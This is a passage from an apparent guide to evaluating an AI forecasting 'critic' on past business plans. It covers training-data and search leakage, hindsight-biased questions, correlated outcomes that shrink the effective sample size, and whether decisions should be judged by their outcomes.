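Waiting for outcomes is slow, so an evaluator will be tempted to give the critic old plans whose results are already on file. The obvious danger is that the critic's underlying model read about the result during training. Even a faint memory can inflate its score. Suppose a critic would honestly give an overrun 70%, the overrun happened, and a half-remembered news story moves the critic halfway to the truth, to 85%. Its Brier loss falls from 0.09 to 0.0225, a cut of 75%. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that moving a fraction *w* of the way to the truth always cuts the loss by a share of

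1 − (1 − *w*)².

The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie tested this check on five leading models, using only questions settled after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five did better on the earlier questions, even though they couldn't have memorised the answers. Models legitimately know more about the months just after their cutoff than about later ones, which can produce the same drop in scores as leakage. Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is free of leakage either.

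A second model can help separate leakage from the effect of the passage of time. Suppose the critic's mean Brier loss is 0.15 on plans settled before its cutoff and 0.21 on later ones. An older model, whose training ended before any of the plans were settled, scores 0.20 and 0.22 on the same two groups. The critic's loss rises by 0.06 and the older model's by 0.02. The difference, 0.04, is the estimated leakage, and adding it to the critic's loss on the earlier plans gives a corrected loss of 0.19. This assumes that the passage of time affects both models equally. If the older model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the correction will be too large.

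Leakage is worst when the outcome was surprising and widely reported. A critic that "predicts" the failure of TSB's migration was probably trained on reports of it, while a small retailer's database move is unlikely to appear in any training data.

Web access is another way for later information to reach the critic. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that later information regularly got through on both Google and DuckDuckGo, across about 390 forecasting questions. The critic should therefore see only documents that the company saved at the time.

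The choice of past cases can also give away the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the question was already settled in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because the Queen would have turned 100 in 2026. Similarly, if a test in 2026 includes only settled questions and asks whether a supplier will go bankrupt before 2030, the answer must be yes.

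Questions written with hindsight can also give away the outcome. Paleka and colleagues found a dataset that asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. "Will the copy stop because the log disk is full?" has the same fault. Which records survive can also depend on the outcome. Reporters write less about a company after it closes, so questions drawn from news reports tend to leave such companies out. A retailer's archive may likewise contain full files on completed projects and famous disasters but almost nothing on projects that were quietly dropped.

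An evaluator can guard against most of this:

- Use plans whose outcomes became known after the model's release. Developers' stated cutoffs are less reliable. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 but, when told that its cutoff was November, gave the correct date of a meeting in mid-November, though it may have guessed.
- Include every plan approved in a fixed period, using the version on file at the time of approval.
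- Have someone who has seen only the plan write the criteria, and ask the same standard questions about every plan.
- Leave out any question that only one of the possible answers could have settled by now.

The first safeguard is slow, and the wait starts again with every new model. By the time 60 plans have finished, the developer may have replaced the critic. A company that can keep running the old version would have to decide whether a proven older critic is better than an untested new one.

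### Why 300 objections may count as 136

The 300 predictions in the example concern only 60 plans, and predictions about the same plan tend to come true or fail together. If each plan has *m* predictions and the outcomes within a plan have a correlation of ρ, then *n* predictions carry about as much information about the overall frequency as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.3, this is 300/2.2, or about 136. The margin of error on the overall frequency of 40% grows from 5.5 points to about 8.

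Making more predictions about each plan adds little. With 20 predictions per plan, the 60 plans would yield 1,200 predictions, equivalent to only about 179 independent ones, and adding more predictions per plan could not raise that above 200. Doubling the number of plans to 120, with five predictions each, would give the equivalent of about 273 independent predictions.

If the experts tend to mark all five predictions about a plan alike, shared luck widens the margin of error on the 15-point gap from about 11 points to 17, so the gap could be chance. If they find some predictions about each plan convincing and others not, an event such as a late supplier affects both groups, and much of the shared luck cancels out. To allow for this, the evaluator can repeatedly draw whole plans at random, with replacement, recalculate the gap each time and see how much it varies. Csaszar and colleagues did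 the same with their 30 ventures, which formed 435 pairs but had only 30 outcomes.

A single event can also affect the outcomes of many plans. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who assumes one side will win an election and bases every other forecast on that guess. Half the time, this forecaster beats more careful rivals on dozens of questions. A critic that assumes a recession could likewise seem accurate on every plan in a year when one occurs, so an evaluator needs plans from several years.

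### Whether outcomes are the right standard

Some decision theorists object to judging decisions by their outcomes at all. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that must decide which claims need a specialist. A claim can look routine on all the available evidence and still turn into an expensive lawsuit. Calling the original decision a mistake would confuse bad luck with bad judgement. Judging by outcomes also gives undeserved credit to careless decisions that happen to turn out well.

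Helzner accepts that outcomes are evidence but wants evaluators also to ask whether a decision-maker's choices are consistent with each other. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) proposes a measure of how closely someone's choices follow the rule of picking the option with the best expected result, given their own beliefs and preferences. Evaluators can use it without knowing the correct answers. Rerunning the critic with a shorter trial copy, as suggested earlier, is a similar test. But a critic can pass every such test and still be wrong, for instance if it consistently overestimates the chance of an overrun by 30 percentage points.

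Helzner's argument is strongest against judging a single decision by its result. It has less force against scoring probabilities, which already allow for chance. For common problems, luck also averages out over many forecasts. Suppose each problem in a set has a 70% chance of occurring, and one critic forecasts 70% for each while another forecasts 50%. On a single problem, the critic who forecast 50% gets the better Brier score 30% of the time. Over 25 independent problems, this falls to about 10%, and over 100 to about 1%.

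The reply fails for rare disasters. Distinguishing a 2% risk of ruin from a 1% risk takes roughly 1,200 independent plans, even if the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the difference. No retailer will switch payment systems that many times. For such risks, the evaluator has to rely on checking the facts and reasoning behind the warning.

An average can also mislead when conditions change. If a critic overstates the risk of an overrun by 20 points with one provider and understates it by 20 points with the next, the errors can cancel out in the average even though every forecast was wrong. More data from the first provider won't help the retailer judge the critic's next warning about the second. The evaluator should therefore report results by period and by type of plan, even though this leaves fewer objections in each group.

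Outcomes alone cannot settle an objection about values, even when there are enough of them to rule out luck. Data from a thousand completed switches could show how often customers get stranded at the till, but not how much the retailer should care. An evaluator can still check whether the critic applies the board's stated priorities consistently to similar plans.
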